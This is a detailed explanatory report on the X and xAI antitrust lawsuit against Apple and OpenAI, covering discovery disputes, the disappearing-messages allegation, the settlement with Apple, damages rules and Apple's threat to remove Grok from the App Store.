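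OpenAI replied that it had already produced precise technical information about the relevant interfaces, through which Apple's software and ChatGPT exchange requests and answers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) of 22 January, OpenAI also offered two compromises. Both sides could agree not to use proprietary source code as evidence, or OpenAI would accept being barred from arguing that its source code made integration infeasible. X and xAI accepted neither.

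Ray refused the request, finding that the code was not relevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded Grok. Even if it had been, he wrote, X and xAI would first have had to look for the information in less sensitive material, which they still had "ample opportunities" to do. He also complained that a case less than five months old already had more than 135 docket entries and "countless discovery disputes".

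9to5Mac's *Judge denies Musk’s bid to force OpenAI to hand over source code* reported that OpenAI had argued it was technically impossible to integrate Grok. Ray was more cautious, mentioning only "any defense of lack of feasibility". OpenAI offered to give up such a defence only where it was based on source code, which left it room to argue, for example, that Apple's engineers would have needed a long time to add Grok.

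The refusal probably did little to hurt X and xAI's case. OpenAI's code could show how ChatGPT works, but connecting Grok to Siri would depend mainly on Apple's software and on Grok.

X and xAI also wanted OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, who had led its work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The court denied the request in early February. Leike had not worked on the Apple integration and had left OpenAI in 2024, according to 9to5Mac's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in antitrust case against Apple and OpenAI*.

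### Requests to super-app companies abroad

X and xAI argue that super apps make it easier for people to switch away from the iPhone. The best evidence would come from Asia, where such apps are common, so they sought documents from at least eight foreign companies. They used the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty that lets a court in one country ask another country's authorities for help obtaining evidence in civil and commercial cases.

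In the letters for Kakao, which runs South Korea's KakaoTalk, and China's Alipay, X and xAI asked how super apps affect customers' ability to switch smartphones and how Apple's policies had affected the two apps. They also asked about revenue, App Store rankings and plans for generative AI, according to 9to5Mac's *New filings reveal what Elon Musk’s lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI is*. The question about switching mattered most. If Kakao had found that its heaviest users changed phone brands more readily than other people, X and xAI would have had data to support one of the most speculative steps in their case.

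The American court approved the request to South Korea, 9to5Mac reported, but South Korea rejected it in January 2026. South Korea has declared under the treaty that it will not grant blanket requests for documents before trial. According to *Korea rejects Elon Musk's motion in dispute against Apple* (Milan, 2026), X and xAI had asked for whole categories of material and defined "documents" to include everything from emails to training materials. They were free to submit a narrower request.

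Singapore later refused four requests concerning Gojek, Grab, GrabTaxi and WeChat. Its Attorney-General's Chambers objected that the requests were too broad and appeared to be part of a "fishing expedition", and that the names given for Gojek and Grab did not match the country's business register. It also considered antitrust claims to be outside the treaty, according to 9to5Mac's *Singapore court denies xAI’s requests for documents in lawsuit*. X and xAI could correct the names and narrow the requests, but redrafting would not resolve the treaty objection. Requests in China, Indonesia, Japan, India and Vietnam were still pending at the time.

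In its article on the Kakao and Alipay letters, 9to5Mac argued that Asia's super apps had succeeded under broadly the same App Store rules that supposedly hold X back. This is a reasonable objection to blaming those rules for the lack of an American super app, though the outlet conceded that success in Asia doesn't prove the rules harmless. The objection has little bearing on whether super apps help people switch phones, which is the question the refusals made harder to answer.

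### The disappearing messages

On 2 February 2026, OpenAI accused xAI of the "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. Its motion concerned Signal and X's XChat, messaging services that can delete messages automatically after a set time.

The main evidence was a sworn declaration by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to 25 July 2025 and had since joined OpenAI. By his account:

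- Disappearing messages were "the default way to communicate within the company". John Hering, an xAI investor and friend of Musk, told him to use them as soon as he was hired.
- He discussed business with Musk only over Signal and XChat, and Musk set those messages to delete themselves within a week.
- Their subjects included xAI's strategy and finances, and how well Grok performed against ChatGPT and other competitors.
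- The more sensitive the information, the sooner the messages disappeared.
- He did not recall anyone at xAI telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already suing OpenAI in another case.

The declaration is strongest on his own exchanges with Musk and weaker on Musk's motive. He stated that Musk chose short deletion times "to ensure that communications were not preserved", but he based this on his dealings with Musk and quoted no instruction from him saying so. Businesses also use messages that delete automatically to guard against leaks and hackers. His new job gives him a reason to favour OpenAI, though making a false statement under oath would be a serious risk for him.

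OpenAI also had to show that xAI had a duty to keep the messages. That duty begins when a company should expect a lawsuit in which the messages could matter. Musk publicly threatened Apple with legal action on 11 August 2025, more than two weeks after the finance chief left. But X and xAI filed a 61-page complaint only two weeks after the threat, so they may well have been preparing it before the finance chief left.

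OpenAI's brief quoted two judges who had criticized how Musk's side handled messages in other lawsuits. In 2022, in Twitter's lawsuit over his purchase of the company, a Delaware judge found it likely that people on Musk's side had let relevant Signal messages delete themselves. In September 2025, a judge in his California case against OpenAI wrote that "something has likely gone significantly wrong" with the production of his text messages. These rulings make the accusation more believable, but neither addressed xAI's conduct in the Apple case.

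xAI's known answer comes from its written responses to OpenAI, which OpenAI described in general terms because the plaintiffs had marked them confidential. In November 2025 OpenAI had asked X and xAI to admit that Musk and other staff had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the lawsuit. They first refused to answer, saying that the question was irrelevant. On 31 December they denied it on the ground that they were not currently aware of any such messages. As OpenAI pointed out, a company that deletes its messages would have none to be aware of.

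OpenAI wanted the judge to stop the deletions, treat the evasive answers as admissions and appoint a neutral expert to investigate. It left punishment for later. A judge who finds that a party destroyed messages to keep them from its opponent can tell the jury to presume the messages were unfavourable to that party, or even dismiss the case. 9to5Mac reported that week that the court had not yet ruled and that neither company had commented. No ruling on the motion has since come to light, so the charge of deliberate destruction remains an allegation, and the court did not dismiss the lawsuit over it.

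### X's complaint about OpenAI

According to Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, X in turn told the court in April that OpenAI had "persistently evaded" its requests for documents, even though the first depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath, were due to begin that month. The two sides settled all the substantive requests in X's motion before Ray's hearing on 13 May, so he never found that OpenAI had evaded anything.

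The parties continued to argue over witnesses in late May, when Apple and OpenAI complained that X was refusing to schedule the required number of depositions (Brewer, 2026, *Apple, OpenAI Say X Is Refusing To Allow Some Depositions*). On 29 May a judge ordered X to make 20 of its employees available for depositions. The judge reasoned that Apple and OpenAI should get the same treatment as X, which the court had already allowed extra depositions (Eslinger, 2026, *'Sauce For The Goose'*).

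### What Apple had to search

On 13 May, Ray also ruled on what X and xAI wanted from Apple. The table is based on that day's *Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas.

| What X and xAI wanted | Ray's decision | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A search of chief executive Tim Cook's files | Refused | They had not explained what Cook's files would add |
| A search of software chief Craig Federighi's files | Granted | He was probably a key decision-maker on Apple's software |
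| Documents on how Apple's deal with Google came about | Granted only for documents that mention possible exclusivity clauses | The full request went beyond what OpenAI's defence had made relevant |
| A search of another employee's files, on competition in smartphones | Refused | The subject far exceeded the scope of the claims |
| Apple's weekly integration reports up to the end of discovery | Granted | The court had extended the deadline for discovery to 31 July |
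| All documents about Apple's rules on its own staff's use of AI | Refused, except for the rules themselves | They had no clear connection to the antitrust claims |

X and xAI had argued that Cook and Federighi both made strategic decisions about the OpenAI deal. Ray found that X and xAI had not shown that Cook was likely to have relevant documents beyond those Apple had already produced and those in Federighi's files. He did not find that Cook stayed out of the deal. The ruling of 13 May covered only the search of Cook's files. Apple had separately asked the court in April to stop X from questioning Cook under oath, according to *Apple Fights X's Bid To Depose Cook Over OpenAI Deal* (Jarvis, 2026).

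The refusal on smartphones is harder to understand. Ray described the lawsuit as a case about the integration of OpenAI's software into Apple Intelligence. Yet X and xAI also accused Apple of monopolizing smartphones, and they could hardly prove that without evidence about iPhone sales and competing phones. They could still use public sales figures and hire economists, but after the refusals in South Korea and Singapore, the ruling was another setback for the part of the case that already depended most on speculation.

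### Musk's email

OpenAI wanted X and xAI to search Musk's email accounts at Tesla and SpaceX, along with his text and XChat messages. His correspondence could show how he judged Grok's position against ChatGPT, and whether he blamed the Apple deal for it at the time. X and xAI objected that they did not represent Tesla or SpaceX and did not control those accounts.

Ray sided with OpenAI on 13 May. He reasoned that Musk controls his business accounts at both companies, and that an executive cannot keep one company's work out of discovery by doing it from another company's account. He gave X and xAI until 3 June to produce the relevant emails and finish handing over XChat and text messages, which they had told him they were still producing.

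On 1 June X and xAI asked Pittman to overturn the email order and suspend it in the meantime. He rejected both requests the next day. According to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*, he wrote that there was "reason to believe" Musk might be conducting X or xAI business from his Tesla and SpaceX accounts, and cited financial updates that xAI's finance chief had sent to Musk's SpaceX address. The search covered only material tied to the claims and defences, according to iGeeksBlog's *Judge orders Musk to hand over Tesla and SpaceX emails*.

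Those updates also matter to the dispute about disappearing messages, because they show that xAI sent some business information for Musk by email. If the man who later joined OpenAI sent them, they would contradict his statement that he discussed business with Musk only over Signal and XChat. But the passages 9to5Mac quoted from Pittman's order do not name the sender, and xAI may have had a different finance chief at the time.

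### What became public about exclusivity, feasibility and harm

None of these rulings settled whether the deal was exclusive. Ray's orders contain the phrase "exclusive arrangement", but he was quoting the complaint. OpenAI called the integration "non-exclusive" in its February brief, which is also only one side's position. The Google documents that Apple had to produce by 17 June could be much better evidence, but they have not become public. They would support Apple and OpenAI if Apple's staff negotiated with Google as though nothing prevented a second partner, and X and xAI if the staff discussed how to get out of a promise to OpenAI.

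The public record shows that OpenAI did not insist on using its source code to argue that integrating Grok wasn't technically feasible. The record contains no test of Grok inside Siri and no estimate of how much work Apple would have needed to do.

There is even less evidence of harm. OpenAI complained in February that X and xAI had produced no internal documents about the barriers they say they face, or about their claim that the integration deprives Grok of training data. Almost six months of discovery remained, so they may have produced some later. No internal messages or user data showing that Grok lost customers to the integration have become public. If xAI's executives discussed such losses mainly in auto-deleting messages, the deletions may have hurt xAI's case as well as OpenAI's defence.

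The public sees only a small part of what the companies exchanged, because they hand most of it directly to each other's lawyers and often mark it confidential. The full contract between Apple and OpenAI is still secret, as are the terms of X and xAI's later settlement with Apple. A court ruled that even OpenAI may not see the settlement terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

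## What happened when X and xAI dropped Apple, and where does the case stand?

On Monday 14 September 2026, X and xAI asked Judge Pittman to dismiss their claims against Apple, and he dismissed them the same day. OpenAI asked to see the terms of the settlement, but the judge refused within the week. OpenAI is now the only defendant, and if it loses, it might have to pay for harm that it and Apple caused together.

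### The week of 14 September

X and xAI's lawyers told the court very little. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) quotes the main sentence of their filing: "Plaintiffs have resolved their claims in this Action against Defendant Apple Inc." Apple did not oppose the request to dismiss the claims. Pittman dismissed them with prejudice, so X and xAI can't bring them again, and left the claims against OpenAI in place.

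At first, reporters couldn't tell whether there was a settlement. Claims Journal's *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026), a Reuters article, noted that the filing gave no reasons and did not mention a settlement. "Resolved" could have meant a payment, a business deal or a decision by X and xAI to give up.

On Tuesday OpenAI filed an emergency motion for the details of Apple's settlement with xAI, which xAI had signed that week, according to Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*. OpenAI argued that the terms might undermine the antitrust claims it still faced.

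The terms could have helped OpenAI. If Apple had agreed to put Grok into Siri, OpenAI could have told the jury that its own contract had never prevented this. If Apple had promised to help X and xAI with evidence, OpenAI could have used that promise to question the reliability of Apple's witnesses. A court would also normally deduct any payment from what OpenAI owed if it lost.

Judge Pittman then ordered Musk's companies and Apple to give him a copy of their settlement for in-camera review, meaning he would read it privately, without OpenAI, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. He had probably issued the order by Wednesday, when AppleInsider's *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his Apple lawsuit* (2026) reported that he wanted to know what was going on. AppleInsider's headline is misleading, because Pittman had already let Musk's companies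 drop their claims against Apple, and the order Law360 describes was about the settlement document.

The judge refused OpenAI's request. According to Law360, he found that the settlement wasn't relevant to the case against OpenAI. He probably ruled on Thursday 17 September, since AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reported the refusal on the 18th.

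The ruling is weak evidence that the settlement doesn't mention ChatGPT. Relevance is a fairly low bar in discovery, so if the judge had read a promise by Apple to testify for X and xAI, or a statement about whether the ChatGPT deal was exclusive, he would probably have let OpenAI see at least that part. But his full reasoning isn't public, and federal courts are generally wary of settlements as evidence. A party can't use one to show that a disputed claim was valid or worthless, because companies also settle to save money and trouble. The ruling also doesn't indicate whether Apple paid anything.

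### What is left of the lawsuit

X and xAI can no longer win anything from Apple in this case. The table shows what that does to each group of claims.

| Claim | Position since 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Apple monopolized smartphones, or tried to | Over |
| OpenAI monopolized chatbots, or tried to | Continues |
| Apple and OpenAI made an agreement that restrained trade | Continues against OpenAI alone |
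| Apple and OpenAI conspired to monopolize | Continues against OpenAI alone |
| The Texas counts | Continue against OpenAI alone |

OpenAI can face trial alone over an agreement with Apple because the law requires two parties to the agreement but lets a plaintiff sue just one of them. X and xAI still have to prove what Apple agreed to, now without Apple as a defendant.

The App Store allegations matter much less now, because they concern Apple's own decisions and can hardly make OpenAI liable unless X and xAI show that OpenAI took part in them. The argument about super apps and iPhone prices is also less useful, because it mainly supported the claim that Apple protected a smartphone monopoly. X and xAI could still use it against OpenAI under the conspiracy claim, but they would have to persuade a jury that OpenAI wanted to help Apple sell phones while it was working on its own device.

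Apple's absence could also help OpenAI, whose lawyers can argue that Apple decided by itself not to add other chatbots. Apple's lawyers will not be there to object to that description.

But OpenAI needs evidence to support that argument, and much of it is at Apple. Federal rules generally don't let a court in Fort Worth force someone who lives and works in California to come and testify in person. If Apple were still a defendant, it would have good reason to send its executives anyway. Now the jury may see them mainly in recorded depositions, if the lawyers questioned them before the settlement. Whether that favours OpenAI depends on what they said, which isn't public.

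X and xAI also asked for a court order to stop the alleged conduct. The judge could still bar OpenAI from demanding or enforcing exclusivity. But with Apple out of the case, he would find it much harder to order changes to Siri, so even a complete victory over OpenAI might not help Grok get integrated into the iPhone's own features.

As Constantin pointed out, a voluntary dismissal is not a finding, so Pittman didn't decide that Apple had behaved lawfully, and no jury in this case will decide whether Apple has a smartphone monopoly. Other authorities could still examine how Apple treats chatbots. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest technology platforms, covers virtual assistants, but the European Commission has never designated one as subject to those rules. In March 2026, European broadcasters asked it to designate assistants including Siri. In April,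 the Commission concluded its first review of the act, calling it "well-suited" to the rise of AI, and saw no need to amend it.

### What OpenAI could owe if it loses

American antitrust law is harsh on a defendant whose alleged partner has settled. Four rules work together:

1. Companies that break antitrust law together share liability for all the harm they cause. A plaintiff can collect the full amount from any one of them, however small its part was.
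2. The court triples the damages that the jury finds.
3. A company that pays can't make its partners contribute. The Supreme Court decided this in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* in 1981, when a concrete company accused of price-fixing wanted its alleged partners to pay part of any judgment against it.
4. The court deducts what other defendants have paid in settlements, and generally does so after tripling.

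If *D* is the harm that the agreement caused X and xAI and *S* is what Apple paid to settle, OpenAI would owe

3*D* − *S*

or nothing, if *S* is larger than 3*D*. X and xAI could also recover reasonable legal fees.

As a hypothetical example, if a jury found $1 billion in damages and Apple had paid $300 million to settle, the court would triple the damages to $3 billion and then subtract the $300 million, so OpenAI would owe $2.7 billion. If the court subtracted first, it would triple the remaining $700 million, and OpenAI would owe $2.1 billion. Courts avoid the second method partly because each dollar from a settlement would reduce the plaintiff's award at trial by three dollars, which would make plaintiffs reluctant to settle.

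The next table uses the same rule with other invented figures.

| Damages found by the jury | Tripled | Apple's payment | OpenAI would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $300 million | $2.7 billion |
| $1 billion | $3 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $50 million | $150 million | $300 million | Nothing |

The last row describes a real possibility. If only a small share of chatbot prompts goes through Siri, the damage to Grok could also be small, and a modest payment from Apple might cover it. X and xAI would then have little money to gain from the trial, though they might still want the verdict or the court order.

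If Apple paid no cash, there may be nothing to deduct. A settlement can consist of business terms, such as better access to some Apple software, and the two sides could dispute what those are worth. In September the judge refused to show OpenAI the settlement because he found it irrelevant to the claims, but that probably doesn't resolve this point. After a verdict against OpenAI, he would need to know the settlement amount to calculate what OpenAI owes.

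These rules cover only harm that Apple and OpenAI caused together. If Apple reduced Grok's downloads by ranking it unfairly and OpenAI had nothing to do with that, OpenAI would owe nothing for the lost downloads. X and xAI therefore need to show how much of their loss came from the ChatGPT agreement, and they have the least public evidence on that point.

OpenAI may be protected by a private agreement. Defendants sometimes agree in advance how to divide a judgment, and business contracts often require one company to cover certain legal costs of the other. Apple's contract with OpenAI is secret, so it isn't known whether it contains such a clause. Without one, Apple's settlement puts OpenAI under more pressure to settle as well. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered the argument that it is unfair for one defendant to pay the whole judgment, and concluded that only Congress could create a right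 to contribution, which would let that defendant recover a share from the others. Congress hasn't done so for antitrust cases.

### Why might they have settled?

None of the companies has explained the settlement, so any account of their reasons is inference. The simplest explanation is that the case had reached a stage at which many lawsuits settle. Discovery was due to end on 31 July, about six weeks before the dismissal, so by then each side should have seen most of the other's evidence and had a better idea of its chances. If the original trial date of 19 October still stood, the dismissal came only five weeks before trial.

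X and xAI had good reasons to drop Apple first. The smartphone claims were the most speculative part of their case, and South Korea and Singapore had refused to help them get evidence about super apps. X and xAI also depend on Apple to distribute their apps to iPhone owners. The details of the settlement are unknown, including whether it affected Grok's place in the App Store.

Apple had reasons to settle even if it expected to win. Settling would avoid a public trial about its contracts and any further attempt to question its chief executive. A verdict that Apple had monopolized smartphones could also have helped plaintiffs in other cases, and the Justice Department was already suing Apple over smartphones.

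Several other events may have played a part.

#### Apple's arrangement with Google

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would be the basis for Apple's next generation of models, including those behind a new version of Siri. Google's technology thus underlies Apple's own features, whereas ChatGPT is a separate service that Siri can use.

The arrangement weakens any claim that Apple had promised to use no AI company except OpenAI. But it doesn't prove Apple was free to add a second chatbot alongside ChatGPT, because a contract could let Apple use other AI companies and still forbid a second chatbot. In May, Magistrate Judge Ray found that documents from the Google deal about possible exclusivity clauses were relevant to the case, 9to5Mac reported.

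Google's role could also reduce the lawsuit's value. If Gemini lets Siri answer more questions itself, Siri will pass fewer to ChatGPT, and Grok will lose less by being left out. X and xAI might then have decided that the access was no longer worth fighting Apple for. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain why the parties settled in September, when the deal with Google was already eight months old.

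#### Opening Siri to other chatbots

Access to Siri is the most obvious thing Apple could have offered xAI. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Denies Harming Musk’s xAI by Teaming Up With OpenAI* (2025) reports that Apple had already told the court it intended to work with other chatbots. If Apple planned to open Siri to several companies anyway, it would have given up little by promising xAI equal treatment.

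The settlement came with no announcement that Grok would join ChatGPT in Siri. The judge's finding that the settlement's terms were irrelevant also counts slightly against the explanation that Apple promised to add Grok, because such a promise would bear on two disputed questions in the remaining case, whether Apple was free to add Grok and whether the integration was technically feasible. But a general plan to open Siri to everyone could have persuaded X and xAI to settle without appearing in the settlement document.

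#### Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI

Apple and OpenAI were no longer on good terms by September. In July, Apple had sued OpenAI, its hardware company io Products, and two former Apple employees in federal court in California, alleging a coordinated scheme to take trade secrets, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*.

OpenAI denies this. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), it wrote that it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets and would have been happy to clarify matters if Apple had raised them before suing. It objected to Apple's request for a preliminary injunction, which would restrict OpenAI while the case is pending, and published its motion to dismiss on 6 August.

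The timing fits better here than with the Google deal, since Apple settled with X and xAI about two months after it sued OpenAI. Companies that defend a case together usually share legal strategy and sometimes confidential documents, which is awkward when one is suing the other. Apple also had less reason to stay in the Texas case for OpenAI's sake, though it must have known that OpenAI would face the remaining claims alone.

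Still, this doesn't show that Apple settled to hurt OpenAI. The California case is about hardware and former employees. In Texas, the two companies still shared an interest in showing that the ChatGPT deal was lawful, and Apple could have had the same reasons to settle if they had been on good terms.

#### Musk's defeats in May and June

Musk's side had lost two other cases against OpenAI earlier in the year. In the first, Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. He sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). After a three-week trial, the jurors decided in May that he had brought his claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust too late, according to *Litigators of the Week* (The American Lawyer, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose.

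In the second case, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring xAI employees to get xAI's trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February but let xAI try again. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but instead to eight employees who left for OpenAI at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

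xAI's new version did no better. On 15 June Lin dismissed it without another chance to amend, because xAI still hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information, Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported. One of the problems was that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI persuaded Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to steal secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

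These defeats left the Texas case as Musk's best remaining chance of winning something from OpenAI in court, which may explain why his companies kept their claims against OpenAI and wanted a simpler trial. The defeats don't explain Apple's decision to settle as well, since a defendant is usually less eager to pay a plaintiff who has just lost twice. If they influenced the settlement at all, they more likely lowered its price than prompted it.

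The defeats are also weak evidence of how the Texas case will end. A jury rejected the first suit because Musk filed it too late, and a judge rejected the second because xAI couldn't connect OpenAI to what xAI's former employees had allegedly done. Neither problem arises in the same form in Texas, where nobody disputes that OpenAI made a deal with Apple, and X and xAI sued within fifteen months of its announcement. The disputes there are over what the deal required and how much harm it did.

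### The case as of late November 2026

On 26 November 2026, 凤凰网 reported that a jury in Fort Worth would hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, with Pittman presiding. By early December, no summary judgment ruling, appeal or change to the trial date in the Texas case had become public.

The new date is more than four months after the one Pittman first set. The reason isn't public, but the court had already extended discovery by ten weeks, which would have left little time to argue summary judgment before October. Pittman could still end the case at summary judgment, for example by ruling that the deal clearly wasn't exclusive.

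OpenAI has chosen Gary Bornstein of the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore as its lead trial lawyer. He also leads the App Store case against Apple for Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, so he would have been an uncomfortable choice while Apple was OpenAI's co-defendant. OpenAI's team also includes lawyers from Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, the firm that helped it win in Oakland in May. John Hughes of Bartlit Beck will lead for X and xAI.

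## How are the removal threat and the lawsuit connected?

When Apple's letter to the senators leaked in April 2026, 9to5Mac, MacRumors and The Next Web all described the removal warning without mentioning the lawsuit. Leeman's *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store* did mention it, saying it was "making matters more complicated" that X and xAI were suing Apple and accusing it of dragging out Grok's reviews, which Apple denies. He didn't explain how the suit complicated matters or give evidence that it had influenced Apple.

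Other writers inferred Apple's motives from its treatment of other apps. AppleInsider argued that powerful owners make an app "harder" to deal with, citing Musk's money and his influence in government. Its evidence was that Apple had removed ICEBlock, the app for reporting immigration agents, and at least 28 deepfake apps, but not Grok. iDrop News also compared Grok with ICEBlock and saw "selective enforcement" in Grok's favour.

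MacDailyNews' *Apple threatened to remove xAI’s Grok from its App Store* uses the same phrase for the opposite complaint, that Apple had singled Grok out or given in to political pressure. MacDailyNews, which recommends Grok to its readers, added that removing apps aggressively could stifle competition. X and xAI make a similar argument in court, but the article doesn't mention their case.

### Did the disputes develop separately?

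The deepfake scandal alone explains quite well when Apple acted and what it demanded, as we would expect if the disputes were independent. X and xAI sued in August 2025, and their case survived the motions to dismiss in November, but Apple is not known to have threatened to remove Grok until the scandal broke around New Year. Regulators in France and Britain, who had no stake in the lawsuit, opened inquiries in the same few weeks. Every reason Apple gives in the published parts of its letter concerns its guidelines, and it approved Grok once xAI had made enough changes.

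Some of the same people were probably involved in both, though. CNBC reported in 2019 that a board of senior Apple executives made the final decision on controversial apps. If Apple still worked that way in January 2026, executives who knew about the lawsuit would have discussed whether to remove Grok. At least one of them would probably have thought about the lawsuit, but it may not have changed their decision.

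### Did the lawsuit make Apple more careful?

Apple had a good legal reason to keep Grok in the store. It had told Judge Pittman that iPhone owners could reach other chatbots through apps and browsers, and that Grok ranked high in the App Store's charts. Removing Grok would have weakened that argument, and OpenAI was relying on a very similar one.

Each update Apple rejected was also potential evidence in the lawsuit. The complaint, quoted in MacTech (2026), alleges that Apple "dragged out" its reviews of competing apps. The two sides were already fighting over discovery in January, so Apple's lawyers had to expect xAI to request the records of any new rejection.

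A company worried about this would give the developer several chances and avoid publicity, and Apple did both. But Apple usually handles disputes with developers privately, so it might have acted the same way without a lawsuit. The best test would be how Apple treated a general-purpose image generator with a similar fault whose owner wasn't suing it. If Apple removed such an app after one failed update, the lawsuit would become a more likely explanation for its patience with Grok. No such case has become public.

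Epic Games's experience shows that a pending lawsuit against Apple doesn't reliably protect a developer. In August 2020 Apple removed Epic's game Fortnite from the App Store because Epic had bypassed Apple's payment system to avoid a 30 percent commission, and Epic sued, according to Fortune (2025). Apple closed Epic's developer account about two weeks later, while the suit was pending. The cases are not closely alike, because Epic broke the payment rule on purpose and refused to back down, whereas xAI kept submitting changes.

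### Was the warning retaliation?

There is no known sign that Apple used the threat to punish xAI for suing or to push it towards a settlement, though either is possible. Apple had a serious reason to act, because Grok had posted sexualized images of real people on a huge scale. Apple's known demands were about content moderation, and its warning is not known to have been timed to an event in the lawsuit.

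Apple also cleared X while it was still rejecting Grok. If Apple had wanted to pressure Musk, X would have been a valuable target, and Apple had already found X in violation.

The threat didn't lead X and xAI to make any visible concession in court. It was over by 30 January, and they continued their lawsuit against Apple for another seven and a half months. They also sought documents from Tim Cook's files and tried to question him under oath.

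Musk is not known to have complained about the threat to remove Grok, even after the letter leaked, which is further evidence against retaliation. In August 2025 he had publicly accused Apple of playing politics over something far less serious, its editors' decision to leave X and Grok off a list. But complaining about the threat would have drawn attention to the images, which gave him a reason to keep quiet. He may also have accepted that Apple had a point.

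### Did Apple have to protect its safety argument?

In their 9 January letter, the three senators told Apple and Google that inaction would "undermine your claims in public and in court" that their app stores are safer than downloading apps directly, according to Senator Ron Wyden's office. Their argument links the deepfakes to antitrust litigation, but mainly to cases other than Musk's.

Apple had made the safety argument at length in *Epic v. Apple*. Epic wanted iPhone owners to be able to install apps from other stores. Apple replied that controlling distribution and having people review every app protects users from malware, fraud and objectionable content.

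The courts largely accepted this. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that human reviewers could catch some threats that automated checks miss, such as an app that tricks people into giving it access to their data. She also found that Apple's closed system gave buyers a real alternative to Android's more open one. A federal appeals court upheld that part of her decision in April 2023, ruling that Apple's security and privacy reasons were genuine and legally valid.

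The senators probably exaggerated the legal danger. Epic showed the court plenty of evidence that Apple's reviews were imperfect, including a message in which Apple's head of fraud prevention compared them to a "plastic butter knife" in a gunfight, but Apple still won on this point. Grok was a worse failure than most, but one more failure would hardly have defeated the same defence.

Still, Apple had reasons to worry about its credibility by 2026. In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found that it had violated her order to let developers direct users to other ways to pay. The evidence included messages in which Apple employees chose the wording of a warning screen partly because it sounded "scary". In its pending suit, the Justice Department also calls Apple's privacy and security arguments an "elastic shield" that stretches or contracts to suit Apple's business. If Apple had done nothing about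 Grok, the department could have cited that as an example.

If this concern drove Apple, we would expect it to have acted soon after the criticism began and kept a record it could show to officials. Apple's letter, which describes the rejections and the warning, is consistent with this. Apple has defended other decisions to politicians in similar terms. In September 2026 it told a lawmaker that it had removed ICEBlock for safety reasons, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026).

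Apple's secrecy fits this explanation less well, because a public warning would have shown that Apple enforced its rules. But it would also have revealed that Apple was still offering an app it considered in breach of them. PhoneArena thought the silence looked like "damage control". That description is fair if Apple was mainly trying to protect its reputation. It isn't known whether Apple first contacted xAI before 9 January. If it did, the senators' argument can't have prompted the contact, although Apple already knew how much its antitrust defence depends on safety.

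### What would a removal have meant in the Texas case?

If Apple had removed Grok, X and xAI would have had a much more serious act to complain about. Their original claims about rankings and slow reviews are hard to prove, and the harm to xAI may have been small. Nobody would have disputed that a removal happened, and xAI could have measured the lost downloads day by day.

X and xAI could have asked Pittman to let them add the removal to their complaint and to order Apple to restore Grok while the case continued. Epic made a similar request in August 2020. Gonzalez Rogers refused to order Fortnite's return because Epic had brought the removal on itself and could have ended it by following the rules. But she stopped Apple from cutting off the developer tools for Unreal Engine, Epic's game-building software, which many other companies used and which had nothing to do with the broken rule.

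By that reasoning, Apple could have removed Grok fairly safely while the app was out of compliance. Removing X as well, after X had fixed its violations, would have looked much more like an attack on a legal opponent.

Judges have disagreed about whether a company may stop dealing with a customer that sues it under antitrust law. In 1962, one federal appeals court allowed a maker of sewing patterns to cut off stores that had sued it, while another ordered a drug company to keep supplying a wholesaler that had sued it, at least temporarily. X and xAI could have cited the second case to argue that removing Grok would help create the monopoly they were suing over.

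#### How a plaintiff shows that a reason is a pretext

Apple would have answered that it removed Grok for safety, and X and xAI would have had to show that this was a pretext, meaning a false reason that hides the real one. In a monopolization case the argument usually goes through three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the conduct harmed competition.
2. The defendant gives a legitimate business reason for it.
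3. The plaintiff shows that the reason is a pretext, or that the harm to competition outweighs the benefit.

The Fifth Circuit pays close attention to the second step. In *Stearns v. FMC*, a 1999 case about equipment for boarding aircraft, the court explained that conduct looks exclusionary when it has no rational business purpose apart from its effect on competitors. A ban on nonconsensual sexual images has such a purpose.

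Plaintiffs have proved pretext by comparing a company's stated reason with its internal documents and behaviour. In an example from the FTC, Dentsply, which makes artificial teeth, gave business reasons for its exclusive contracts. A federal court didn't believe them, partly because Dentsply's managers had written about the need to "tie up dealers" so that competitors couldn't get started.

There is no known message in which an Apple executive welcomed the scandal as a way to hurt xAI, and no known decision to let ChatGPT make images like those that got Grok into trouble. Either would have been useful evidence for Grok. In Reuters's tests, ChatGPT refused requests for such images.

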